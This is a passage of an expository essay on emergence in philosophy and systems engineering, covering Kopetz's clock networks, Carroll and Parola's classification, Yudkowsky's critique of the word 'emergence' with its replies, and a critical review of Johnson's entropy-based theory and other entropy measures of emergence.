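Kopetz and colleagues reply instead that micro and macro causes restrict different degrees of freedom, or ways in which a part could vary. They illustrate this with a network of computers that keep a common time. Each computer has a clock driven by a crystal, and physical laws fix how fast the crystal vibrates. The network cannot change that rate, but it can change the count of ticks that each clock stores. The computers exchange readings, calculate an agreed time and correct their own counts. A network that must tolerate *k* faulty clocks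 needs at least 3*k* + 1 clocks, so four clocks can tolerate one faulty clock.

The example shows how engineers divide control between levels, but it does not weaken Kim's third step, because the messages and circuits that correct the counts belong to the micro level as much as the crystals do. The dispute makes little difference to prediction here. An engineer who knows the crystals, the messages and the correction rule can work out what the clocks will do, whether or not the network as a whole counts as a cause.

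### A classification without surprise

Carroll and Parola (2024) raise a similar difficulty for strong emergence in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*. They argue that a theory of the parts should predict what a collection of them will do. If the prediction is right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts, and if it is wrong, the theory was wrong or incomplete.

To see what options remain, they classify emergence by how a macro theory relates to a micro theory, and leave surprise out of it. The link between the theories is a coarse-graining, a map Φ that groups many micro states into one macro state. Let *M* be one step of the micro rule and *N* one step of the macro rule. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if, for every micro state *a* in the range where the macro theory applies,

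Φ(*M*(*a*)) = *N*(Φ(*a*)),

at least approximately. In words, it makes no difference whether the forecaster runs the detailed rule and then groups, or groups first and then runs the simpler rule. Most ways of discarding detail fail this test. Granovetter's first crowd passes it, because the proportion now rioting and the spread of thresholds fix the next proportion. Once friends count double, the same grouping fails, because it matters whose friends are rioting.

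| Type | Relation between whole and parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The map passes the test, and the micro theory need not divide into parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics |
| 1, local | Each macro object consists of a specific group of micro parts; the map may be simple (1a) or little shorter than a full list (1b) | The Earth's centre of mass (1a); moving patterns in the Game of Life (1b) |
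| 2, nonlocal | Macro objects depend on widely scattered parts, or interact in ways that look nonlocal from below | A treaty between states |
| 3, augmented | The macro theory has extra variables that the micro state does not fix | Some theories of consciousness |

Types 0 to 2 are versions of weak emergence, and Type 3 is close to strong emergence. Carroll and Parola avoid their dilemma in Type 3 by supposing that the micro theory is accurate only when few parts interact. The rule for each part contains an extra term that is zero in small experiments but nonzero in certain large arrangements. Type 2 allows a similar term, but it depends only on the micro parts, so a complete micro theory would include it. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect Type 3 terms for fundamental particles, but suggest that Type 3 might be more natural where the parts are themselves complex,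 such as cells or people. The designer of a system that includes people therefore has some reason to doubt that a rule that held in every small trial will hold in the full system.

### What the views imply for prediction

None of these views implies that the whole can be predicted from a list of its parts alone, since even addition depends on a law of composition. The table applies to a forecaster who also has the plan for connecting the components.

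| View | Can someone predict the whole from the design of its components? |
|---|---|
| Wimsatt, on aggregates | Yes, by adding up, once experience has shown that the quantities do add |
| Broad | Yes, if laws of composition learned from other systems carry over; an emergent property requires a look at a whole of the same kind first |
| Bedau, on weak emergence | Yes, but only by simulation, and only with full facts about outside influences and chance events |
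| Chalmers | Not consciousness, without extra laws; probably everything else in principle, though he leaves room for unknown large-scale effects |
| Kim | The whole adds no causes of its own, so a forecaster who knows all the micro causes has left nothing out |
| Kopetz and colleagues | Only if the forecaster includes the constraints that the whole places on its parts |
| Carroll and Parola | Yes in principle for Types 0 to 2, though tests on a few parts may miss a Type 2 effect; no for Type 3 |

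## Yudkowsky's argument that emergence explains nothing

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that calling a property emergent tells people nothing about it. Most philosophers assume that it does tell people something, though they disagree about which properties are emergent. Yudkowsky's essay, part of a series on errors in reasoning, compares emergence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and to vitalism, the discarded belief that a special force animates living things.

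Hillis (1988), a computer designer, had made a similar complaint before Yudkowsky. He wrote that the idea of intelligence as emergent behaviour was popular largely because it seemed inscrutable. It let people accept that thought has physical causes while denying that anyone could explain it in terms of its parts. For those who feared a mechanical account of the mind, ignorance of the details was "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

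### The argument step by step

The essay is a polemic, but its argument fits into seven steps.

1. People usually define emergent phenomena as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements.
2. Taken literally, that definition covers everything larger than a single quark, so the label hardly distinguishes one phenomenon from another.
3. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new prediction about how minds behave.
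4. The label comes with no internal model whose parts a person could alter in thought to see what would follow.
5. An explanation has to lead people to expect some outcomes rather than others.
6. "Emergence" is therefore not an explanation.
7. People who hear it still feel that they have an answer, so they lose the curiosity that might have led them to a real one.

The essay's conclusion depends on the unstated requirement that an explanation lead us to expect some outcomes rather than others. The claim about quarks matters less, because even if the definition covered only traffic jams, a planner who learned that a jam was emergent would not know how long it would last.

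Yudkowsky objects to using the noun "emergence" as an explanation, but he accepts the phrase "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model. For example, he accepts that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles. The explanation comes from the model, since "arises from" would do just as well there, and nobody would accept "arisence" as an explanation of chemistry. Similarly, if a planner hears that a traffic jam emerges because each driver reacts late and has to brake harder than the driver ahead, the planner can work out that quicker reactions would weaken the jam. The planner can't infer anything like that from the statement "the jam is an emergent phenomenon".

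The noun "emergence" seems to have become a topic in its own right fairly late. According to Holme's *A better way of thinking about emergence*, early complexity researchers mostly wrote about the emergence of something in particular, such as metabolism. Holme suspects that this changed when the word became a buzzword, when John Holland published *Emergence* in 1998, and when physicists took an interest. The physicists adopted Philip Anderson's 1972 paper "More Is Different", which was cited 79 times in its second decade and 3,650 times in its fifth.

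### Deleting the word, or writing "magic"

*The Futility of Emergence* offers two tests. A reader can delete "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the meaning changes, or replace it with "magical" and see whether the sentence conveys any less.

An investigator might report that a blackout was "an emergent behaviour of the linked power and telephone networks". Deleting "emergent" makes it "a behaviour" of those networks, and replacing the word with "magical" makes it "a magical behaviour". The operators can't learn from any of the three versions how long the next blackout will last or which link to change.

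A more useful report would say that the blackout emerged from a loop between the power and telephone networks. The telephone exchanges had lost power, and the engineers needed telephones to coordinate the restart of the power stations. Writing "magically emerged" in that report would be silly but harmless, because the report would still describe the mechanism, and operators could infer from it that batteries at the exchanges would shorten the next blackout.

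In the next essay of the series, *Say Not "Complexity"*, Yudkowsky recalls asking his future colleague Marcello how an AI might discover how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello started to say that it would need "complexity". Yudkowsky objected that the word did not concentrate probability, meaning that it did not make any one way of solving the cube more likely than the others. The same objection applies to "emergence". Tomorrow's traffic jam will be emergent whether it is one kilometre long or ten, so the label "emergent" has zero bits of mutual information with the jam's length.

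The two men later made a habit of saying "X magically does Y" to mark any step they did not understand. Someone writing a design document could likewise replace "emergent resilience" with "the networks magically recover" until somebody has worked out how they recover. Yudkowsky grants in the same essay that complexity has exact mathematical definitions, and that only particular uses of a concept are right or wrong. By that standard, "emergence" could have legitimate uses too, and his critics have proposed several.

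### What the word rules out

The investigator's sentence did lose something when the word went. "Emergent" implied that neither network would have failed in that way alone.

One reader of the essay made a similar point with a traffic jam. A motorist stuck on a motorway may suspect a ten-car pile-up ahead. Calling the jam emergent means it has no such cause, so the motorist can expect to reach the front and find the road open. That prediction matters to an authority deciding whether to send a recovery truck. Other readers pointed out that the word rules out a central controller, such as the queen that people once thought ran the bee colony. Applied to life, it rules out the vital force to which Yudkowsky compared emergence. The concept also counters the argument that a machine cannot understand Chinese because none of its logic gates does.

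In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, DragonGod (2017) turned this into a general defence. DragonGod argues that anyone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain predicts that no single neuron is conscious to any degree, and that one conscious neuron would refute the claim. DragonGod compares "emergent" with "recursive", which programmers use for a method that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Knowing that the sorting method quicksort is recursive doesn't tell anyone how to write it, but it does narrow the search. Deleting "recursive" therefore loses information, and DragonGod holds that deleting "emergent" does too. DragonGod also rejects the claim that everything above quarks is emergent, because elementary particles already have size and mass.

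A commenter called gjm replied that this definition is still too broad. No neuron weighs more than a kilogram but a brain does, so "weighing more than a kilogram" would be an emergent property of brains. Some writers exclude such cases by requiring a property of a different kind, but gjm considers this requirement as vague as the word it was meant to clarify. The "new kind" test of Kopetz and colleagues does exclude the brain's weight, because the concept of weight already applies to a neuron. In cases such as traffic, though, the result depends on how someone describes the parts.

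Yudkowsky gave a different answer in 2009, after the programmer Eric Raymond had defended the word "emergence". Yudkowsky wrote that people kept telling him the word had a useful meaning, but the meaning was different every time. Systems engineers' definitions do vary, which supports his point. But writers also disagree about what "cause" and "intelligence" mean, and the usual remedy is for each writer to define the term.

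When a writer does so, the word "emergence" can indicate where to look for an explanation, but the motorist who expects an open road still does not know why the cars stopped.

### A field of study and a class of hard problems

Some readers took "emergence" to be the name of a subject, like "ecology", and hoped for a general theory of it. In the discussion of DragonGod's reply, gjm doubted that so broad a category could support one, because parts combine in so many ways that there may be little to say about all of them. Better evidence for such a theory would be researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, often finding unexpected uses for one another's work. Some models do have uses in more than one field. The threshold model that Granovetter applied to riots, for example, now also describes how harmful behaviour spreads through institutions. But the threshold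 rule made that transfer possible, and it would have worked just as well if nobody had called either case emergent.

Holme keeps the word "emergence", but only as a name for explaining the behaviour of a whole from the level below, just as "causation" is a name for explaining one event by another at the same level. People explain a fire by its particular cause, not by "causality". Similarly, a model of a starling flock explains the flock's movements by the rules that each bird follows. Holme does not claim that the word "emergence" explains anything by itself, so Yudkowsky would have little reason to object.

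Researchers who study such systems have also warned that the regularities of a whole need not resemble the mechanisms of its parts. Loosemore made this point to Yudkowsky in 2006, a year before the essay, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. A designer who wants a machine to reason by probability theory should therefore not assume that its inner mechanisms do so too. Macy and Evtushenko's crowd of willing rioters, none of whom would go first, illustrates the danger of such an assumption.

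Another group of readers used "emergent" for problems with no easy shortcut. One cited Langton's ant, a simulated ant on an endless grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and flips the colour of each square it visits. For a few hundred steps it draws simple, often symmetrical patterns, and then its path looks random. After roughly 10,000 steps it begins to build a diagonal "highway" by repeating a cycle of 104 steps. The reader called the highway emergent because they knew every rule but had no simpler explanation of why it appears.

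This use is close to Bedau's weak emergence, and it implies that forecasters should run the simulation instead of looking for a formula. That advice might be wrong, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. It may also apply to only part of the process. Once the highway has begun, anyone can calculate where the ant will be a million steps later, provided the squares ahead are blank. Even if the advice is right, it is about how to forecast the highway and doesn't explain it.

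### Superconductivity and the 2025 critique

Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism were perfect examples of emergence. Superconductivity is the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials when they are cold enough, and ferromagnetism is the kind of magnetism found in iron. He agreed and added, "So are non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism. That's the problem." If the label "emergent" fits whether or not a metal superconducts, it cannot help anyone predict which metals will.

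Another reader disagreed, arguing that a piece of metal that does not superconduct consists of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared. Someone else suggested that the two meant different things by "non-superconductivity". The term can mean ordinary conduction, which itself depends on interactions among many electrons and atoms, or merely the absence of superconductivity.

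The exchange came up again in 2025, when a new critique of the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky's answer fails on either reading. If he meant ordinary conduction, two different phenomena are both emergent, which is no more a problem than two different animals both being mammals. If he meant the absence of superconductivity, a label that covered both would be empty, but the absence is not emergent.

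The charge that the word "emergent" applies to everything does not hold for this narrower use, but the narrower use still does not help a forecaster. The riot in Granovetter's first crowd counts as emergent and the inaction in his second does not, so the forecaster has to know which outcome will occur before applying the word.

The 2025 critique proposed a narrower meaning of "emergent", limited to wholes that are more intricately ordered than their parts and that fit some large-scale pattern better than they fit a description of the parts. Eyes, for instance, have evolved separately in more than 20 species and from different cells, so they have little in common except what they do. Slime moulds searching for food grow networks that resemble the Tokyo rail system. The heat and noise of traffic would not count, because they add no order. The critique argued that recognising such patterns helps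 people predict, since what they know about one system suggests questions about another.

Commenters found the definition hard to apply and asked what "complex" and "aligned" meant. One objected that giving an old word a new meaning does not answer a criticism of how people used the word. Another replied that analogies support predictions only when the two systems have similar internal workings. Companies compete and go bankrupt much as organisms compete and die, but a company's offshoots inherit far less from it than an animal's young do, so evolutionary theory is a poor guide to companies. A railway planner could learn something useful from slime moulds if both networks involve the same trade-offs, but would have to check that first.

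*The Futility of Emergence* argues against using "emergence" as an explanation but cites nobody who does. In 2025, a commenter searched the web for "the power of emergence" and soon found an interview in which the science writer Steven Johnson called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems". Others replied that Johnson was speaking loosely and had gone on to describe ants following simple rules. A search for such a suggestive phrase shows that some people use the word this way, but not how common this is.

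### An empty label and an unpredictable property

A property may still be predictable even if the word "emergent" explains nothing about it. Gas pressure is an example. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook entry also called *Emergent Properties*, points out that no single molecule has a pressure, so pressure is emergent in the weakest and most common sense. Physicists can nevertheless predict it well in advance. Calling the pressure in a tank emergent doesn't help an engineer predict it, but the engineer can predict that doubling the number of molecules in a thin gas, at the same volume and temperature, will double the pressure.

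The same goes for Granovetter's two crowds. A forecaster who knows only that a crowd's behaviour will depend on how the people interact cannot tell which crowd it is, but one who also knows the thresholds and the rule for joining in can predict the outcome.

Shalizi also questions definitions that make unpredictability part of emergence, because we can know only that people cannot predict a property with their present abilities, not that it is unpredictable in principle. And if "predict" means to foresee, whether a property counts as unpredictable depends partly on the order of discovery, since scientists usually notice a large-scale phenomenon first and then look for a theory of the parts that explains it. Under Shalizi's own definition, large-scale variables emerge from small-scale ones if they are a function of them and can be predicted more efficiently than the small-scale ones, so emergence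 makes forecasting easier.

Yudkowsky did not think that emergent behaviour was beyond prediction. In *Artificial Addition* (2007) he treats "It is emergent!" and "It is unknowable!" as the same error, because people who say either do not admit that they lack an insight someone could have. His argument therefore does not support engineers who blame a failure on the inherent unpredictability of complex systems.

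### Artificial addition and trained networks

*Artificial Addition* is a parable about AI research, set in a world where people add numbers by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators store addition facts that experts have typed in, for numbers up to one hundred, and return an error for "two hundred plus two hundred". Commentators suggest ways to improve the calculators without trying to find out what addition is. Some want to store more facts, or let a machine learn them from the Web. Others would copy evolution, wait for computers as powerful as the brain, or find a bottom-up way to make arithmetic "emerge". One suggests training neural networks to add without anyone understanding how they do it.

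Yudkowsky's moral was that clever attempts to get around one's own ignorance fail: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Large language models are evidence against this, because their builders trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Web, and the networks gained abilities that nobody had programmed into them. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) concludes that several approaches Yudkowsky mocked in the parable have worked for AI.

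The post's author blames the comparison with arithmetic. Learning language and how to generalise from examples is a roundabout way to build an adding machine, because neither is part of arithmetic. But both are parts of intelligence, and text is a sensible place to start because people have written down much of what they know. The author suspects that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to have a simple core, perhaps a principle of probability theory, from which the other abilities would follow. The author also noted that language models were still poor at calculation, though later models are much better.

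A commenter on the same post defended Yudkowsky, arguing that the parable was about understanding, not about whether a machine could be built. If a network learns to add and its makers are as confused about addition as before, building it was not a way of understanding addition. This defence saves part of the argument, but Yudkowsky also predicted that such schemes would fail, writing that "somehow the clever ideas never work", and he was wrong. The builders did need insights, but mostly into how to train networks and much less into how intelligence works.

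The success of trained networks does not make "emergence" an explanation. Saying that arithmetic emerged during training does not explain why it appeared, which sums the network will get wrong, or what the next network will learn to do. It also does not show that these questions are unanswerable. A developer might forecast the next network's abilities from the record of earlier ones without being able to explain how those abilities arise.

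## The theory that rising entropy causes emergence

If unexpected emergence had a measurable cause, engineers could watch for that cause without knowing what form the emergence would take. *A Theory of Emergence and Entropy in Systems of Systems* (Johnson, Tolk and Sousa-Poza, 2013) proposes that rising entropy is such a cause, and that it comes early enough to serve as a "leading indicator". Johnson later developed a different version of the theory in a doctoral dissertation, using a computer simulation and a threshold borrowed from chemistry.

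### From lost information to surprise

The 2013 paper begins with an army. Senior officers make decisions from the reports they receive, and soldiers carry out the orders while dealing with the enemy, civilians, local politicians and their own equipment. As long as information flows freely, the officers know where the troops are and what they will do next. The theory concerns what happens when it doesn't:

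1. Something reduces the flow of information between the soldiers (the micro level) and the command (the macro level).
2. With less to hold them to the plan, the units can end up in a larger number of different states.
3. Johnson and colleagues call this growth in possible states an increase in entropy.
4. Some of the new states are ones that nobody expected, and these are the emergent behaviour.

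An officer who could measure the entropy would therefore see it rise before the surprise happened. The theory covers only surprises, because Johnson and colleagues call observed events emergent when they are interesting patterns that nobody predicted. An air defence network that protects a city as planned would not count as emergence.

### The four elements

Information, the first of the theory's four elements, plays the role that energy plays in physics. It includes orders, news, social norms and feedback on errors. A missing message can also be informative, as when a patrol fails to report at its usual hour.

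Systems can exchange information only if they share symbols, assign them the same meanings and use them in the same way. Two radar stations may both be able to process the number 40 and still misdirect a missile if one measures distance in miles and the other in kilometres.

The third element is cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct states something can take, and a regulator is a part that keeps other parts' outputs within limits. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) expresses variety as Shannon entropy. For a given variety of disturbances from the environment, the minimum achievable variety of outcomes falls only if the regulator's variety rises.

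Suppose an air defence network faces eight equally likely kinds of attack and has four possible responses, and that two different attacks met by the same response always end differently. Then the defenders cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 8 ÷ 4 = 2. There are 3 bits of uncertainty about the attack, and four responses can remove at most 2, which leaves at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The defenders would need at least eight responses to make the outcome the same every time.

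Johnson and colleagues restate the law as a minimum ratio of regulating subsystems to regulated ones. This changes the law's meaning, because ten batteries that all fire the same missile on the same order offer no more responses than one. They argue that when a system falls below the required ratio, its regulators can no longer obtain and exchange the information they need, and the system becomes emergent.

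The last element is dispersal and decay. Possible interactions multiply, or disperse, as systems become better at recognising one another and exchanging information, and decay as that ability fades. Here, more exchange makes the whole more emergent.

Both a shortage of information (through the third element) and an abundance of it (through the fourth) can therefore produce emergence. The paper's introduction attributes emergence to a reduced flow of information, but its main statement of the theory is that "increasing information" leads to disorder. A designer would add communication links to follow the introduction, but might remove some to follow the main statement. Both could be true if more interaction increased the information managers need faster than the information they receive. An engineer would then have to measure both amounts, but the paper's formula includes only the amount needed.

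### A ratio in place of Shannon's entropy

The formula adapts a rule from thermodynamics, in which the heat supplied to a body divided by its temperature gives the change in its entropy. Johnson and colleagues replace both heat and temperature with requisite information, meaning the information needed to control the system:

*S* = requisite information at a later time ÷ requisite information at the start.

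If commanders needed 1,000 reports a day at first and now need 2,000, *S* is 2. *S* is not Shannon entropy, or even a rough substitute for it. A perfectly predictable machine has a Shannon entropy of zero, a switch with two equally likely positions has 1 bit, and a lock with 1,024 equally likely combinations has 10 bits. Yet *S* is 1 for all three if the information needed to control them hasn't changed.

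The paper offers two rules for calculating *S* for the whole system of systems. If the constituent systems are truly independent, an engineer adds their values of *S*. If they interact, the engineer multiplies the values together and then by a constant. The paper gives this constant as less than zero, which is probably a misprint, because a negative constant would make the whole's entropy fall whenever a part's entropy rose.

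Shannon's entropy works differently even if the constant is positive. The entropy of a pair is the sum of the two separate entropies minus their mutual information, so for a given uncertainty about each part, any dependence between them reduces the uncertainty about the pair. A theory in which interaction raises entropy needs a further reason why the parts themselves become less certain.

Johnson and colleagues present the formulas as a conceptual framework and acknowledge that a method for finding requisite information "still needs to be determined". Without one, nobody can calculate *S* for a real system or check whether it rises before a surprise.

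Shannon's entropy would not give engineers the promised warning either. It measures how surprising an outcome is, on average, to someone who knows the probabilities, so by definition outcomes become harder to guess as it rises. A lottery with a million equally likely tickets has about 20 bits of entropy, but nothing unexpected happens when somebody wins.

The theory fits unexpected emergence particularly badly, because the designers gave the behaviour little or no probability beforehand. If a police chief is certain that Granovetter's first crowd will stay calm, the entropy calculated from the chief's probabilities is zero until all 100 people riot. Entropy calculated from the crowd's actual behaviour might rise before the riot if the crowd first became visibly more erratic, but nothing in Granovetter's model makes that happen.

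### The ant colony

The 2013 paper works through the example of an ant colony rather than presenting measurements. Ants leave scent markers called pheromones as they search for food or carry it to the nest. Other ants wander at random until they find a scent to follow. The scent evaporates, food runs out and obstacles appear, so the trails keep changing.

Johnson and colleagues describe the colony's entropy as low at first, when few ants have completed a trip and there are few paths. As more ants succeed, they leave more scent and interact more. The network of paths grows and shifts, and an observer finds it harder to say exactly where the paths will run. Johnson and colleagues describe this growing disorder as rising entropy and the changing network as emergence.

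Whether entropy rises depends on what the observer counts. If an ant has found no scent and is equally likely to step in any of eight directions, its next step has 3 bits of entropy. On a trail, where the ant can go only forwards or back, the step has at most 1 bit. By this count, entropy falls as trails form. If the observer counts possible trail maps instead, entropy may well rise as food sources come and go. Johnson and colleagues did not calculate entropy by either method.

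The example also can't show that entropy gives early warning, because the shifting network of paths is the evidence for both the entropy and the emergence, so an observer would see them at the same moment. The example doesn't test all four elements either. The paper concedes that requisite variety "is not apparent" in the colony, and suggests treating the ants that search for food as regulators of those that carry it home, and vice versa.

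### Ice, steam and the middle ground

The paper also uses the example of heated matter, which in its account changes from a solid with "maximum order and no emergence" to a gas with the most disorder and the most emergence. However, superconductivity and ferromagnetism, which are standard examples of emergence, appear when a material cools and its entropy falls. A gas is also one of the easier wholes to predict, since a simple rule gives its pressure.

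Other researchers expect emergence to peak between order and disorder. *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation* (2022) describes how Chris Langton varied the randomness of cellular automata, the grid models that include the Game of Life, and found the most emergent behaviour at an intermediate level. Structures can't develop in a system that is too rigid or last in one that is too random. Bedau's two altered rules for the Game of Life produced something like these two extremes.

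A defender could reply that Langton was looking for lasting structure, while the 2013 theory is about surprise. The distinction is fair, but it means that ice and steam give the theory little support, because steam does not surprise people.

### Six factors and a tipping point

The 2013 paper ends by describing the question of whether entropy causes emergence as still under study. *A General Theory of Emergence in Engineered Systems* (Johnson, 2016) lists entropy among the measurable signs of emergence and states that these signs do not cause it. It attributes emergence instead to six other factors, which together determine whether a system passes a tipping point.

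The idea of a tipping point comes from endothermic chemical reactions, which absorb energy. Heat bends the bonds between molecules, but if the energy absorbed stays below an activation threshold, the heat escapes and the substance returns to its former state. Above the threshold, the bonds break and a new substance forms. Johnson replaces energy with information. In his theory, a system that receives enough information produces emergent effects, which he defines as "approximately underivable" from the components and their relationships.

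His Information Ratio of Emergence is

(information now − information at the start) ÷ (threshold − information at the start),

and emergence occurs when it reaches 1. In his example a system starts with 1,000 units of information and has a threshold of 2,000, so it must gain 1,000 units. In one run its information peaks at 1,772. The ratio is 772 ÷ 1,000, or 0.77, and the system sinks back to 1,000 with no emergence. In another run the peak is 2,046, which gives 1,046 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.05. Emergence occurs, and the system settles at 1,250.

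Johnson fixed each of the six factors in turn at a low, middle or high value and let the other five vary at random. He ran the simulation 115 times for each setting. The last three columns give the percentage of runs in which emergence occurred.

| Factor | Meaning | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | Information available outside the system ÷ threshold | 0 | 0 | 23.5 |
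| Reception-to-transmission multiple | Speed of taking information in relative to sending it out | 0 | 0 | 15.65 |
| Component concentration | Added amount of a component relative to all components | 1.74 | 2.61 | 4.35 |
| Degrees of freedom | How freely components can change state | 1.74 | 2.61 | 4.35 |
| Interoperability | Ability to exchange information and use it | 1.74 | 2.61 | 4.35 |
| Variety of regulators | Range of states open to the components that control others | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

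When all six factors varied, emergence occurred in one of 115 runs (0.87 percent), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 5 percent. Johnson chose 115 runs to estimate the average peak of the ratio, and measuring how often a rare event occurs takes many more. Chance probably explains why emergence occurred twice when component concentration was fixed at its lowest value and once when it varied.

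The activation ratio and the reception-to-transmission multiple clearly matter in the model. The identical results for concentration, freedom and interoperability are less informative, because Johnson did not know how strongly these factors act and assumed formulas in which each, at full strength, speeds up the intake of information by 20 to 22 percent.

Johnson's discussion of regulators contradicts his table. He writes that emergence does not occur when their variety is zero, but the table shows one case of emergence at zero and none at the maximum. The table agrees with his theory, in which regulators block information and so raise the threshold, so the sentence in the discussion is probably a slip. However, the difference between zero and maximum variety is only one run. His chemical analogy doesn't support the theory on this point either, because it pairs regulators with catalysts, which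 lower the threshold.

### Tests that could hardly fail

Johnson derived three propositions from the theory and reports that the simulation confirmed all of them. The first is that emergence becomes more probable as the ratio approaches 1. He found a correlation of 0.95 between the average ratio and the share of time periods in which the ratio was 1 or more. But the simulation defines emergence as a ratio of 1 or more, so this correlation is to be expected, just as towns with higher average temperatures can be expected to have more days above 30 degrees. The third proposition, that emergence comes sooner as the ratio approaches 1, has the same weakness, because its correlation of −0.92 is between the average ratio and the time when the ratio first reaches 1.

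According to the second proposition, emergence requires an activation ratio of at least 1. This follows from Johnson's formulas by simple algebra. A system can't end up with more information than is available outside it, so it never reaches the threshold if the available amount is lower. He then ran the simulation with activation ratios below 1, and no run produced emergence.

The program was slightly less constrained than the algebra. Its activation ratio uses the threshold's initial value of 2,000, but removing all variety from the regulators lowers the actual threshold to 1,800. With 1,900 units available outside, the activation ratio would be only 0.95, but a system that kept everything it received could reach (1,900 − 1,000) ÷ (1,800 − 1,000) = 1.125. No run did so, probably because the simulated system sends information out while it is still taking it in. The code also adds random noise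 to the ratio, which is not part of the theory and could have pushed a run above 1. The test could therefore have failed, but a failure would only have shown that the code differed from the formulas.

The simulation contains no emergent behaviour in the ordinary sense. It tracks the total information in one system, with no separate cars, radars or people that could interact and do something unexpected. Johnson concludes that the experiments showed a causal relationship between the six factors and emergence, although he noted earlier that he had not established statistical causal significance. The factors change the ratio in the program because he wrote equations that make them do so.

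### What an engineer would need to know

Johnson acknowledges several of the theory's limits. He does not explain how to measure the factors, how to control them or exactly how they interact. The formulas for four of them are assumptions, and he never applied the theory to a real system. The factors also affect only whether and how fast emergence occurs, not "the nature of the actual emergent effect". By Yudkowsky's test, an operator would therefore learn no more from a forecast of emergent effects than from one of "magical effects".

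One of Johnson's own examples shows how hard the ratio would be to use. In an experimental computer network, each client kept a list of preferred servers and moved any server it could not reach to the bottom. The designers expected the clients to spread out, but as the network grew, the clients converged on the same servers, overloading them and making the network unstable. An engineer using the ratio to forecast this would need to know how much information the network could absorb before it became emergent. That amount is the theory's threshold, but the theory gives no way to find it before the network has failed. The engineer could more easily simulate a few thousand clients following the preference rule.

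Johnson also suggests limiting the ratio according to how critical a system is. In his illustration, a life-support system rated 10 on a scale from 1 to 10 might have a maximum ratio of 1 ÷ 10, while a video game could have a much higher maximum. Such limits would be a convenient safety rule, but no one can measure the ratio.

### Later work

Johnson and two colleagues returned to thermodynamic concepts in a chapter of *Emergent Behavior in Complex Systems Engineering*, a collection edited by Mittal, Diallo and Tolk (2018). Nobody seems to have independently tested the 2013 theory or the six factors on a real system. This lack of testing is common in the field. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of software engineering for systems of systems, describes research on their emergent behaviour as "mostly theoretical".

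Engineers can look for unwanted emergence in a model of one particular system. Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, studied an autonomous boat on a search and rescue mission. They tested planned combinations of conditions and used regression, a statistical method for relating results to conditions, to find the conditions under which the model fell short of a set measure of effectiveness. This approach needs a detailed model and an agreed definition of success, and the results apply only to that boat. But its operators can learn from them which conditions to worry about, which they could not learn from Johnson's ratio.

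Entropy itself can be measured in a real or simulated system once someone decides which states to count, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) surveys several measures of emergence that use it. A recent example is *CAMO* (2026), which scores a simulated delivery platform by how unpredictable its delays are. The entropy *H* comes from the differences between promised and actual delivery times, and *H*₀ is its value when the platform works best, about 1.16. The emergence score is

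*Y* = 1 − exp(−(*H* − *H*₀) ÷ *H*₀).

The score is 0 when entropy is at its best value and about 0.63 when entropy has doubled. Anyone with the delivery records could calculate it, which is a clear advance on requisite information. But because the score is a function of entropy, it can't be used to show whether entropy rises before emergence. To test the 2013 theory, researchers would have to identify the unexpected behaviour separately and then check whether it came before or after the rise in entropy. The score can also miss a failure. If every order arrived exactly one hour late, the delays would have zero entropy, and the platform would get a lower emergence score than when it was working at its best.

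## Measuring emergence with entropy and information

Johnson and colleagues expected entropy to rise before emergence. Other researchers define emergence directly in terms of entropy, but disagree about whether more emergence means lower or higher entropy. Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, count a fall in entropy as emergence, while Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, assign the most emergence to the most random systems. Several other measures are based on how well a description of the whole predicts or controls what happens next, rather than on order and disorder. A reader can calculate most of these measures by hand for very small systems, and even there they give conflicting answers.

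### Eight agents gather in one cell

Suppose eight agents, such as small robots, each start in a different one of eight cells. An agent picked at random is equally likely to be in any cell, so its location has 3 bits of entropy. The agents then all move to the same cell. An observer who can see which cell that is knows where every agent is, so the entropy is 0 bits.

Mnif and Müller-Schloer define emergence as order that forms from disorder through self-organisation. People can often see this happening, but a machine that organises itself must detect it automatically, so Mnif and Müller-Schloer designed a controller with emergence detectors. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that their measure is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, corrected for any change in how the observer describes the system. The gathering scores 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the observer stops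 recording which cell each agent is in and records only whether it is in the left or right half of the area, entropy drops from 3 bits to 1 although no agent has moved, and the correction removes those 2 bits.

Gershenson and Fernández instead divide the information that comes out of a process by the information that went in. If the input is random, the result is the entropy of the output on a scale from 0 to 1. The scattered agents score 1 and the gathered agents score 0, so gathering is a complete loss of emergence by this measure but 3 bits of emergence by the earlier one.

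Gershenson and Fernández accept that random processes score highest, because a random output is entirely new information. They call the opposite quantity, 1 minus emergence, self-organisation, and by that measure the agents go from 0 to 1. So part of the conflict is only about names. *Emergence in artificial life* (2021), which uses the same measure, acknowledges that other measures aren't wrong, since their usefulness depends on the context. An engineer installing an emergence detector still has to know whether it will respond to order or to noise.

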